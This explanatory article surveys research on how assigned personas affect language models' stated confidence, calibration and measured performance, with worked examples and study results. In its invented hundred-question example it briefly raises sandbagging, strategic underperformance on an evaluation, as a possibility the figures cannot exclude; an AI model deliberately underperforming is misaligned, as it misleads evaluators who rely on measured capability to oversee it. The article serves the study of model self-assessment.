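# Whether a Language Model's View of Its Own Abilities Changes with the Role It Plays

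## What does it mean for a model to judge its own abilities in a role?

A large language model is a neural network that developers train on a vast body of text to predict what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. A user can ask a model to answer as a physician, a ten-year-old or a pirate, and then ask it, still in that role, how well it expects to do on a task. A model playing a child may put its chance of solving an equation at one in five. The same model with no special instructions may put it at nine in ten, and solve the equation. It is unclear whether the first figure describes the child, the model or neither. This matters to anyone who wants to learn what an AI system can do by asking it.

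A role, or persona, is the character or identity a model is instructed or trained to speak as. This includes the ordinary "assistant", the character users get if they don't ask for another.

### How a model comes to speak as someone

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the tokens so far, $P(w_{n+1} \mid w_1 \ldots w_n)$. A program draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and repeats. This procedure doesn't specify who is speaking, but the training text comes from many kinds of speakers, and predicting it well requires inferring something about them. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across documents from one speaker. Because these persist, a model that infers them can better predict that speaker's next sentence.

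*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes dialogue models as role-players, an account that later writers built on. To turn a raw model into a chatbot, a developer starts the conversation with hidden text that describes one of the participants and gives sample dialogue. The model then generates the most plausible continuation, which is whatever someone fitting that description would say. Every further turn adds to the description or overwrites part of it, so a user can talk the chatbot into a role quite different from the one its developer wrote.

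Shanahan and colleagues compared a chatbot to a performer in improvised theatre, because the model does not commit to one character in advance. In their example, a user playing 20 questions asks the chatbot to think of an object, then gives up guessing and asks for the answer. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers, because no object had been fixed at the start. A role's abilities may be just as unsettled. "A child" has no particular age or schooling until the text supplies them, and two runs of the same prompt may supply different ones.

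The 2023 account covered base models, which have had no training beyond text prediction, and described the effect of further training as unclear. That is a large gap, since the chatbots people use have all had further training. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) updates this account. They propose that pre-training, the first phase, teaches a model to simulate many characters. Post-training, in which developers reward the replies they prefer, then refines one of these characters, called the Assistant. Some evidence from inside models fits this view. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports internal directions for character traits within the first 0.22% of the pre-training of OLMo-3, an open model, and these remained largely effective for steering the model after post-training. Marks and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic, are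 unsure how complete their account is.

A role can come from a prompt or from training. The usual prompt is the system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used system prompts to assign 275 roles, with five prompts for each, to Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so the role remains after the prompt is removed. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) makes a similar distinction between "situational" role-play, which a prompt can start and stop, and the lasting performance of the Assistant that post-training produces.

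A model told to play a role may not fully adopt it. When Lu and colleagues told models to be a lawyer or a debugger, the models typically took on the work but still identified themselves as AI, so the researchers had a second model sort replies into full, partial and no role-play. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) also distinguishes the persona a system prompt requests from the behaviour the model expresses. If an experiment finds that a role has no effect on self-assessment, the reason may be that the model never took on the role. The default Assistant persona used for comparison is not neutral either. Lu and colleagues concluded that post-training ties models only loosely to this persona, and they saw models drift away from it in emotional conversations and in conversations about the model's own nature.

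### Four things a role might change

Claimed ability is a model's description of how well it can do a task, or has done it. When the claim is a number or phrase attached to one or more answers, it is called stated confidence. Measured performance is the score the model gets under one prompt. Claimed ability and measured performance need separate measurements. For example, in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models for the probability of success on each of 1,140 Python programming tasks, and had them attempt the tasks in a separate prompt. They switched off extended reasoning because a model could otherwise solve the task before giving a probability, which would then be a report on finished work rather than a forecast.

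Effort is how much work a model puts in, including how long it reasons, how many attempts it makes, and whether it stops early or abstains, for example by answering "I don't know". It is easy to mistake for ability. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) give an unusually clear example in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*. They trained small open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B) on a few hundred brief reactions to everyday events, written from the standpoint of someone who feels incapable, and trained matching versions on reactions from someone who feels capable. When "I don't know" was an option, the "incapable" versions chose it 6.8 to 15.8 percentage points more often than the "capable" ones. Without that option, the two versions answered about the same number of factual questions correctly, with differences between −1.8 and +2.2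 points. If a test had counted every "I don't know" as an error, the "incapable" versions would have wrongly appeared to have lost knowledge.

Elicited capability, the fourth notion, is the best performance evaluators can get from a model with reasonable prompting, tools or further training. The role-play account makes this notion necessary. Milička (2024), in *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models*, argued that nobody can test a model's abilities without simulating some character. If so, "the model cannot do this" means that the tester has not found a character, among those the model can produce, who can do it. Shanahan and colleagues made the related point that the underlying system is at least as capable as all its characters together.

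A role in a prompt therefore cannot lower elicited capability, because the evaluator can delete the prompt. If an expert role raises the score, it shows that the earlier estimate was too low, not that the model has become more capable. A role that comes from training is harder to assess, because the weights have changed and the evaluator may have to train the model again to find out what it can still do.

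A model that scores low in a role may be playing the part or may lack the ability. Marks and colleagues illustrate this ambiguity with a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have intended the mistake or may not have known better. Similarly, a model that misses a fractions problem while playing a child may be unable to solve it, but if it solves the problem under an ordinary prompt, it becomes much more likely that the mistake was part of the role.

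The size of a role's effect also depends on what the scorer counts. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) compares characters that share one build and differ only in their persona specification. Their factual accuracy held steady, but their tone and humour varied sharply, and the completeness of their factual answers varied too. Scoring the answers for completeness would therefore have shown a difference between the characters that scoring for correctness did not.

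### What "belief" means here

Here, saying that a model "believes" it is bad at algebra means only that it shows a stable pattern of answers and choices. The model gives itself low odds of answering algebra questions correctly, abstains from them more often and picks other tasks when it can, and it keeps doing so when the wording changes. Wu and colleagues use "belief" in this functional sense and make no claim about experience. The philosopher Chalmers uses the term "quasi-beliefs" in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*.

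A model's judgement of its own abilities must be stable to count as a belief, and this is the hardest requirement to meet. Shanahan and colleagues proposed regenerating a reply many times, because a system that is making things up will give answers that vary widely in meaning, while one with wrong information in its weights will keep giving much the same answer. Models can fail such tests when asked about themselves. Before doing any training, Wu and colleagues gave ten open models a questionnaire on whether they were capable, worthy or lovable, and in six of the ten the most frequent self-description changed with the system prompt. A single answer to "are you good at this?" is therefore poor evidence of a belief. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) also found, in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, that prompted roles changed models' statements with little change in their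 internal representations of truth.

### Calibration and discrimination

A model's confidence can be accurate in two senses. The model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct, so about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. It discriminates well if it is more confident on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong.

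The common measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. The evaluator sorts answers into groups with similar confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, ignores the sign, and averages the differences with larger groups counting for more:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

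Here $N$ is the number of answers, $M$ is the number of groups, and $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in group $m$. In that group, $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of answers that are correct and $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$ is the mean confidence. A perfect score is zero. The score depends on where the evaluator sets the boundaries between groups. Researchers rarely justify that choice, according to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026).

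A model can also have a perfect ECE when its confidence gives no hint of which answers to trust. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, point out that this happens when a model gets 70% of its answers right and states 70% confidence in every one. Discrimination therefore needs its own measure, usually the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn incorrect one. AUROC is how often the bet wins, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. It depends only on how the answers rank by confidence, so adding ten points to every confidence doesn't change it.

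That property is useful for studying roles, because boasting is part of how some characters talk. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that stated confidence doesn't separate whether a model registers its uncertainty internally from whether it puts that uncertainty into words accurately. They also distinguish stated confidence from the probabilities a model assigns to its own tokens and from behaviour such as hedging or refusing. A model can be well calibrated on one of these signals and poorly calibrated on another.

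### One hundred questions in three roles

In an invented example, a model answers the same 100 questions three times, as an assistant, an expert and a child. Before each answer, it states the chance that it will be correct. In every role it uses just two confidence levels, a higher one for the same 60 questions and a lower one for the other 40.

| Role | Confidence on the 60 | Correct of 60 | Confidence on the 40 | Correct of 40 | Mean confidence | Score | Gap | ECE | AUROC |
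|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 85% | 48 | 60% | 22 | 75% | 70% | +5 | 0.05 | 0.64 |
| Expert | 95% | 48 | 70% | 22 | 85% | 70% | +15 | 0.15 | 0.64 |
| Child | 50% | 36 | 25% | 14 | 40% | 50% | −10 | 0.10 | 0.62 |

The gap is mean confidence minus score, in percentage points, which is how Barkan and colleagues measure overconfidence. The assistant's accuracy is 80% on the 60 questions and 55% on the 40, each five points below its stated confidence, so its ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.05. In the AUROC column, a correct and an incorrect answer given with equal confidence count as half a win.

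The expert role changes only the model's stated confidence, which rises by ten points. The score stays at 70, so the gap between confidence and score grows by the same amount. AUROC doesn't change because the model ranks the questions by confidence in the same order in both roles.

In the child role, the model's confidence is 35 points lower than in the assistant role, and its score is 20 points lower. So 20 points of the fall in confidence match the drop in score, and the other 15 are extra modesty, which moves the gap between confidence and score from +5 to −10. An evaluator who looked only at confidence would overstate the drop in performance, and one who looked only at scores would miss that the model had gone from slightly overconfident to underconfident.

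The table does not show why the child's score fell. Suppose 15 of the child's 50 misses were "I don't know", and the model, still playing the child, gets all 15 right when that option is removed. The score rises to 65. Abstention, which belongs under effort, then accounts for 15 of the 20 lost points, and five remain unexplained. These figures cannot show whether any of the misses were sandbagging, which is strategic underperformance on an evaluation.

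Finally, suppose evaluators drop the roles, let the model reason at length with a calculator, and find that it gets 82 correct. This is their estimate of elicited capability, and it is the same for all three roles because the weights are the same. The child's average claim of 40% is ten points too low as a forecast of the score in that role, but 42 points too low as an estimate of what the model can do. The question "how likely are you to get this right?" can be read either way.

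## How well do models judge their own abilities when no role is assigned?

A role that raises a model's confidence by ten points worsens its calibration if it was already overconfident, but may improve it if the model was underconfident. Comparisons between roles usually start with the default Assistant, which is asked directly how likely it is to succeed. Most models overestimate how often they will succeed when asked this way. Their estimates still partly predict which tasks they will get right, and there is evidence that confidence affects what models choose to do.

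### Forecasts and costly decisions

In the first experiment of a December 2025 study, Barkan and colleagues asked Llama, GPT and Claude models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to predict whether they would solve each of 1,140 Python tasks. The prompt assigned no character, but it gave the models a reason to be cautious by warning that failing a task after predicting success would be "a very costly mistake". Every model still overestimated its success rate. Most had an AUROC above 0.5, meaning their predictions distinguished the tasks they would solve from those they would fail better than chance.

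More capable models were not generally better at judging their own abilities. In the Llama and GPT families, neither overconfidence nor discrimination showed a trend with capability. In the Claude family, overconfidence fell with each increase in general capability and discrimination seemed to improve, but most Claude models still discriminated less well than several Llama and GPT models.

In the second experiment, the prompt cast the model as a software contractor, itself a light role, and offered it nine coding contracts in a row. A correct solution earned $1 and a wrong one lost $1. Before each contract, the model estimated its chance of success and accepted or declined. It could still see its earlier contracts and their outcomes. The researchers drew the tasks from 271 that all the original models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed, and arranged them so that a model could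 fulfil half the contracts on average.

This design separates confidence from discrimination. If a model accepts a share $a$ of the contracts it can fulfil and a share $b$ of those it can't, its expected profit per contract is $(a-b)/2$ dollars. A model with perfect foresight earns 50 cents per contract. A model that accepts every contract breaks even on average, however well it ranks the tasks, because $a$ and $b$ are both 1.

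Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted fewer contracts over time, and by the fifth it was accepting about half. Its profits rose even though its discrimination did not improve. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also learned to earn substantially more, mainly by declining more contracts. GPT-4.1 barely changed its estimates, and its profit stayed near zero. No model fully corrected its estimates, which still averaged above 50% for every model after eight contracts.

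Barkan and colleagues then checked whether the choices made sense given the models' own estimates. At each level of accumulated profit $w$, they looked for a confidence threshold $p_T(w)$ above which the model accepted and below which it declined. Such thresholds accounted for nearly all decisions. A rational agent whose confidence is exactly at the threshold is indifferent between accepting and declining, so

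$$p_T(w)\,u(w+1) + \bigl(1-p_T(w)\bigr)\,u(w-1) = u(w),$$

where $u(w)$ is the value that the model's choices imply for a profit of $w$. Setting $u(0)=0$ and $u(1)=1$ fixes the scale, and the other values follow one at a time. Suppose a model with no profit yet accepts only when its confidence is above 70%. Then $0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times u(-1) = 0$, which gives $u(-1) \approx -2.3$. For this model, losing a dollar counts more than twice as much as gaining one.

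All the models behaved as if more profit was better, and all were averse to risk, so their choices were roughly rational given their expectations. They chose badly because they overestimated their chances of success. Risk aversion also explains why a modest fall in Sonnet 3.5's confidence led it to accept far fewer contracts.

One weakness in this evidence is that the model gave its estimate and its decision in the same reply, with the estimate first. It may have picked a decision to fit the number it had just written. If so, the consistency between the two is weaker evidence of what drives its choices elsewhere.

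### Estimates during longer work

In the third experiment by Barkan and colleagues, models did not consistently judge their chances of success better once they had started work. Ten OpenAI and Claude models attempted 499 software repairs from the benchmark SWE-Bench Verified, with up to 70 tool calls for each, and gave a new estimate after every call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became substantially less overconfident. Four of the ten models distinguished their successes from their failures significantly better after submitting their work than after the first step, and models with extended reasoning did no better than those without it.

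The Sonnet models' discrimination first rose, then fell below its starting level. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would go on to solve, which separated those tasks from the rest, but it later rose gradually on tasks they would fail as well.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found similar overconfidence in newer models on 100 harder repairs. A second copy of the model estimated the probability that the first copy would succeed or had succeeded. It could read the code but not run it. After seeing the finished work, GPT-5.2-Codex estimated a 73% success rate on average, when the true rate was 35%. Gemini 3 Pro estimated 77% against a true 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 61% against 27%. The estimates were also poor at distinguishing successes from failures, with AUROCs of 0.58, 0.51 and 0.55. All three models did slightly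 better when they judged the task before work began, but with only 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance.

Unlike the Sonnet models, Opus 4.5 lost confidence as the work went on. Its average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters. This drop did little to distinguish success from failure, since the estimates fell by 46 points on tasks it solved and by 38 on tasks it failed. The prompts may partly explain the difference from the Sonnet models, because Kaddour and colleagues told the copy reviewing the work to look for signs of confusion.

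Asking the reviewer to look for bugs before giving an estimate reduced overconfidence in all three models. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell by about the same amount on good and bad repairs (11 and 12 points), so its calibration improved but its ability to tell them apart did not. The other two models' estimates fell more on bad repairs than on good ones, but the difference was not statistically reliable.

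### Ratings of effort and ability

Models can also assess themselves with ratings instead of probabilities. In *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026), 12 models answered questions from 38 tasks and then rated each answer from 1 to 10 on seven scales. Effort, understanding and ability concerned competence, while pleasantness, self-esteem and relevance to the model's goals were closer to feelings. The models rated confidence last so that it would not influence the other ratings. They included GPT-5.2 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.0 Flash and several open models, the smallest with 3 billion parameters.

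Ratings of effort and ability usually predicted failure at least as well as confidence did. On standard tasks, the best single rating beat confidence by an average of 10.1 AUROC points for proprietary models and 8.4 for open ones. On hard tasks, the gains were 6.7 and 8.9 points, respectively. These figures somewhat overstate the advantage over confidence because they use whichever rating did best for each model. Effort also added the most information when combined with confidence. The feeling-related ratings added very little on their own.

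A high effort rating counts as a prediction of failure. This works well for reasoning, where a harder problem takes more steps and so has more chances for error. It works less well for recall, since a wrong date takes no more work to produce than a right one. The results fit this explanation. Effort was most often the best predictor on reasoning tasks, while confidence and ability were the best predictors more often on recall tasks.

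Effort ratings seem to depend on the model as well as the question. Larger models reported less effort than smaller ones on the same tasks, while the corresponding pattern for confidence was weaker and inconsistent. Effort still predicted failure after Bhattacharyya and colleagues controlled for the length of the question and answer, and largely did after they controlled for outside ratings of difficulty. Effort was also less over-optimistic than confidence, but that comparison is harder to interpret because a 1–10 effort rating isn't a probability, and the researchers had to rescale it before measuring its calibration. The AUROC results avoid this problem because they use only the order of the ratings.

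The team then had models reflect before answering hard questions and let them abstain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 28.2% right when it had to answer every question. When it could abstain, it was right on 32.2% of the questions it answered. That rose to 35.2% when it first considered its confidence, 39.4% when it considered effort, and 41.5% when it considered confidence, effort and ability together. Gemini 3.0 Flash barely improved, from 52.4% to at most 53.2%. Its ratings before the task helped predict failure, but it made little use of them when deciding whether to answer.

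In *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025) tested whether models can predict which questions they will find hard. Each model ranked four exam questions by how hard it expected to find them, then answered each in a separate session. Questions it got wrong counted as harder than those it got right, and within each group, questions that took more tokens counted as harder. Large models put about 70% of pairs in the right order and small ones about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Models with extended reasoning answered more questions correctly than comparable models without it (88.2% against 80.1%), but were no better at ranking them by difficulty (68.3% against 68.7%).

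Other forecasts in the benchmark were worse. o4-mini did best at predicting whether particular words would appear in its own lists of associations, and it was right 63% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 32% at predicting whether it would answer a request or refuse. A correct forecast also doesn't prove that a model has special knowledge of itself, since a model can rank questions by how hard they generally are. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) makes the similar point that accurate self-reports may come from hints in the prompt, or from what the model has learned about language models as a group, rather than from access to its own workings.

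### Stated confidence and answer probabilities

Researchers with access to a model's token probabilities can compare its stated confidence with the probability it gives its answer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* for 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. On eight tasks with a fixed set of answers, each model picked an option and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The researchers also recorded the probability the model gave to that option relative to the others.

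Across individual questions, the correlation between the two measures averaged 0.135, which means one measure accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the other. When Zhang and colleagues averaged each measure over whole tasks, the correlation between the averages rose to 0.48. Much of that correlation comes from mixing two kinds of model. Instruction-tuned models, which have been further trained to follow requests, tend to be high on both measures, while base models are lower on both. Within the tuned models, the correlation between averages was about zero.

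Instruction tuning, which helps produce the default Assistant, had mixed effects. Tuned models had a slightly higher question-by-question correlation than base models (0.172 against 0.118), though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Their stated confidence was clearly worse calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.287 against 0.191. Zhang and colleagues trace much of the weak agreement to how models use the scale. If a model gives nearly every answer a 9, its ratings can't separate strong answers from weak ones. This may be another reason why asking about effort sometimes helps. A wider spread of ratings went with higher correlation but also with larger numerical gaps between the two measures, so spreading ratings out does not by itself make them accurate. Praise and criticism in the prompt raised stated confidence without bringing it closer to the answer probabilities.

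A low correlation doesn't show which of the two measures is wrong. Answer probability has several faults of its own:

- It covers only the options on offer. The probabilities must add up to 1, so one option can get a high share even if the model has little evidence for any of them.
- It can be badly calibrated. In a separate experiment on GPT-4o, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, had to divide the model's raw scores by about four before converting them to probabilities that matched its accuracy.
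- In larger tuned models it is often close to 1, which leaves little variation for stated confidence to track.

The two measures can also agree for a bad reason. On one of the eight tasks, which asked models to spot a humorous misspelling of a film or band name, accuracy was fairly low but the correlation was high. Zhang and colleagues suggest that confidence there may have followed how familiar the names looked.

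### Whether confidence guides what a model does

The two measures agree only weakly, so stated confidence might not affect what a model does. Kumaran and colleagues tested whether confidence, by either measure, affects a model's decision to abstain. They used 1,000 factual questions with four options each, and tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model, all released in 2025 or earlier. The models first answered every question, then rated in a separate prompt how likely each answer was to be correct. Later they saw the questions again with a fifth option, to abstain. This order avoids the weakness in the contract experiment, because the models rated their confidence before they had a decision to justify.

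GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions the second time. The calibrated probability it had given its answer the first time predicted these choices much better than the question's difficulty, its topic, or how easily outside sources could supply the answer. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%. In all four models, stated confidence also predicted abstention, even after the researchers controlled for answer probability, although it predicted correctness less well than answer probability did.

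In the causal test, the researchers compared Gemma's internal activations on questions where it strongly favoured an answer with those on questions where it came closer to abstaining, and took the difference as a "confidence" direction. They then added or subtracted that direction while Gemma worked on 500 other questions. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of these without the intervention. Subtracting the direction raised abstention to 66.5%, and adding it cut abstention to 7.0%. As the share of questions Gemma answered rose from a third to nearly all, its accuracy on those it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%.

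Part of this result follows from how Kumaran and colleagues found the direction. They defined high confidence as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining, so the direction may partly represent a readiness to answer. They estimate that about 67% of the effect came from a shift of probability from abstaining to the real answers, and about 26% from a change in the rule linking confidence to abstention. The 67% figure may also partly reflect readiness to answer, since it includes the probability of abstaining. The experiment shows convincingly that an internal state controls abstention in Gemma, but it is less certain that this state is confidence in the ordinary sense.

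The team also trained probes, which are simple classifiers and predictors, on Gemma's activations just before it answered. The activations predicted both answer probability and stated confidence, and much of the information they held about each was independent of the other. They predicted whether the answer was correct much less well, with an AUROC of 0.59. Gemma's activations therefore held more information about its confidence than either measure captured, but this doesn't show that it had hidden knowledge of which answers were correct.

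### Results on the newest models

Tests on models from the second half of 2026 show overconfidence ranging from none to more than 50 points. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, had models read values from charts. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) tested models on telling real faces from generated ones. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked for forecasts on computer tasks that a model does by typing commands. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) includes two GPT-6 models that judged whether text contained invented claims. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, used open mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis.

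| Model | Task | Mean confidence minus success rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Reading charts | −7.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Reading charts | +0.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Reading charts | +13.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Spotting generated portraits | −5.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Spotting generated portraits | +0.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | Command-line tasks, two benchmarks | +13 and +15 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Command-line tasks, two benchmarks | +38 and +41 |
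| GPT-6 Sol | Judging invented claims | +16 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Judging invented claims | +18 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | Solving open conjectures | +51 |

Overconfidence depends at least as much on the task as on the model. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 both got 97% of the chart questions right, which leaves almost no room for overconfidence. Even among the specialised judges in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, the dataset accounted for 58% of the variation in overconfidence and the model for 15%. A model can also greatly overestimate its chances on a task it can't do. On one command-line task, Qwen3.5-9B and the much stronger GLM-5.2 both estimated an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

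The gap between estimated and actual success was largest on the conjectures. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra chose 100 problems that it thought it had at least an even chance of solving, and the researchers removed 13 that were already solved, badly posed or otherwise unsuitable. Its average estimate for the remaining 87 was 61.7%, but it solved only nine (10.3%). Selecting only problems with high estimates exaggerates overconfidence, because it favors problems where the model guessed too high over those where it guessed too low, but this is unlikely to explain a gap of 51 points. The estimates were still useful for ranking the problems, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher and 5 of the other 70.

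Discrimination varies as widely as calibration. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether models could judge an author's age. The correlation between confidence and correctness was 0.12 for Claude Fable 5 and about zero for GPT-5.6 Sol, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 were more confident when they were wrong. Discrimination was much better on trivia in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026). On 99 questions, Claude Sonnet 5 reached an AUROC of 0.937 and DeepSeek Flash 0.956, though these figures rest on only eight and nine wrong answers, respectively.

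Meyer and colleagues also kept each answer fixed and reworded the request for confidence without changing its meaning. In one version they asked for the chance that the answer was wrong and subtracted it from 100%. Confidence moved by an average of 4 to 8 points, and between 4% and 9% of answers crossed an 80% cut-off. An experiment that finds a shift of that size when a model takes on a role therefore needs a comparison with neutral rewordings, because the change in wording alone may have caused the shift.

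## Does a role change how able a model says it is?

A role usually changes the confidence a model states, often with little change in its score. In the main experiment on this question, models gave higher confidence estimates for an expert than for a layperson, although they answered questions about equally well in both roles. However, the prompts referred to the expert and the layperson as if they were other people, so a low estimate for the layperson may be a correct description of the character rather than a claim about the model.

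### Asking for confidence without an answer

In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested three models from the first half of 2024 (Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o) on multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. The high-school and college questions came from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, and the hardest came from GPQA, a set written by people with a PhD or studying for one.

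To keep a model's answers from influencing its stated confidence, the researchers' method, answer-free confidence estimation, puts the same ten questions in two separate prompts. In response to one, the model gives only the letters of the options it chooses, from which the researchers measure its accuracy. In response to the other, it estimates how many of the ten questions it can answer correctly, from 0 to 10, without giving any answers or explanation. An estimate of 7 counts as 70% confidence.

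This lowered calibration error compared with asking for an answer and a confidence figure together. Averaged over the nine combinations of subject and level, expected calibration error fell from 27.0% to 14.5% for Llama, from 33.2% to 13.8% for Claude and from 23.2% to 13.2% for GPT-4o. (The paper's summary column swaps the averages for Claude and GPT-4o, as its subject-by-subject figures show, so the 58.4% reduction it credits to GPT-4o belongs to Claude.)

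Most of the gain came on hard questions, where the models had been most overconfident. On 100 open-ended factual questions from another test, SimpleQA, GPT-4o's average confidence fell from 87% to 25%, while it got 31% right under the first method and 36% under the second. It therefore went from far too confident to somewhat underconfident. On easy questions the method could make calibration worse. Llama got 90% of the college biology questions right under both methods, but its calibration error rose from 1.4% to 17.1%. Part of the improvement therefore comes from lower confidence in general, though GPT-4o's estimates followed the difficulty of the questions more closely than the other two models' did.

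Separate prompts are useful in a study of roles because a role can then affect the estimate and the answers independently, and the model can't adjust its estimate to suit an answer it has just written. But the two prompts may measure different things.

### Experts, laypeople and a random person

The role experiment adapts work by Don Moore and Paul Healy, who studied how people judge their own test scores and those of others. People tend to underestimate their scores on easy tests and overestimate them on hard ones. They make the same errors, but larger, when judging the scores of other people, whom they know less about. So they tend to think they did better than others on an easy test and worse than others on a hard one.

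Xu and colleagues used three roles: an expert in the subject, a layperson and a "randomly chosen person". For each role they calculated what they call an overplacement score:

$$S = (C_{\text{role}} - A_{\text{role}}) - (C_{\text{self}} - A_{\text{self}})$$

$C_{\text{role}}$ is the share of questions the model expects the role to get right, and $A_{\text{role}}$ is the share the model gets right when it answers in that role. $C_{\text{self}}$ and $A_{\text{self}}$ are the same quantities with no role. A positive score here means that the model overestimates the role more than it overestimates itself. This is the reverse of overplacement in psychology, which means ranking oneself too high compared with others.

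All three models had positive scores for the expert and negative scores for the layperson. Llama and GPT-4o also had clearly negative scores for the random person, while Claude's estimates for that role were close to balanced. Accuracy stayed roughly the same in every role. When $A_{\text{role}}$ and $A_{\text{self}}$ are equal, they cancel out and the score is the difference between two estimates. The paper presents these results as charts, so the direction of each shift is clearer than its size.

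Xu and colleagues conclude that expert personas easily inflate models' confidence. They also suggest that estimating confidence and answering questions are separate processes, because roles changed the models' stated confidence but barely changed their accuracy. Accuracy may have held steady for a simpler reason. The answering prompt assigned the role and requested only option letters, with no instruction to make the mistakes a layperson would make, so a model could adopt the role and still answer as well as it could.

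### Whose ability does the number describe?

The paper's main text describes models adopting a role and then estimating their confidence, but the prompt template in its appendix introduces someone called A, describes A as an expert or layperson in the subject, and asks how many questions A can answer correctly "after considering A's ability". So the model answers the questions as "you" but estimates how well "A" would do. *Mitigating Overconfidence in Large Language Models*, a 2024 workshop version of the study, accurately describes this part as comparing models' self-assessment with their "assessment of experts and laymen".

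The wording changes what the scores mean. Suppose a model with no role expects to get 7 of 10 questions right and gets 6. It then estimates that a layperson would get 3, but gets 6 when answering as a layperson. The score is (3 − 6) − (7 − 6) = −4, which looks like severe underconfidence in the role. But if real laypeople get 3 of these questions right, the estimate was correct. Using their actual score in the formula gives (3 − 3) − (7 − 6) = −1, which comes entirely from the model's overconfidence about itself.

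If the estimate was about a person, Claude's near-zero score for the random person means it expected that person to do about as well as Claude itself would. Xu and colleagues count this score as good calibration. But Claude got almost 90% of the biology questions right at both high-school and college level, and a person picked at random probably would not. On this reading, Claude misjudged people more than the other models did, even though it appeared well calibrated.

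The estimates for A and the model's estimates for itself also differ in more than the role, because one prompt asks about "A" and the other about "you", and that change alone can matter. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, 2026) found that models became less overconfident about an answer when the prompt presented it as the user's instead of their own, and that calibration improved by up to 26%. The change in wording can't explain the difference between the expert and the layperson, since both estimates were about A. But that difference mainly shows that models correctly expect experts to know more than laypeople.

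Better-worded questions could separate the possible readings. Suppose typical laypeople get 3 of 10 test questions right, and a model gets 6 whether or not it is playing a layperson. An evaluator gives the model that role and asks it four questions. The table shows the expected answers in three cases: the role changes only the character the model describes, it also changes the model's forecast of its score in the role, or it changes both of these and the model's view of its underlying ability.

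| Question | Only the character changes | Forecast in the role also changes | View of its own ability also changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many can you answer correctly? | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| How many would a typical layperson get right? | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| How many of the answers you are about to give will match the answer key? | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| How many would you get right as a language model with no assigned role? | 6 | 6 | 3 |

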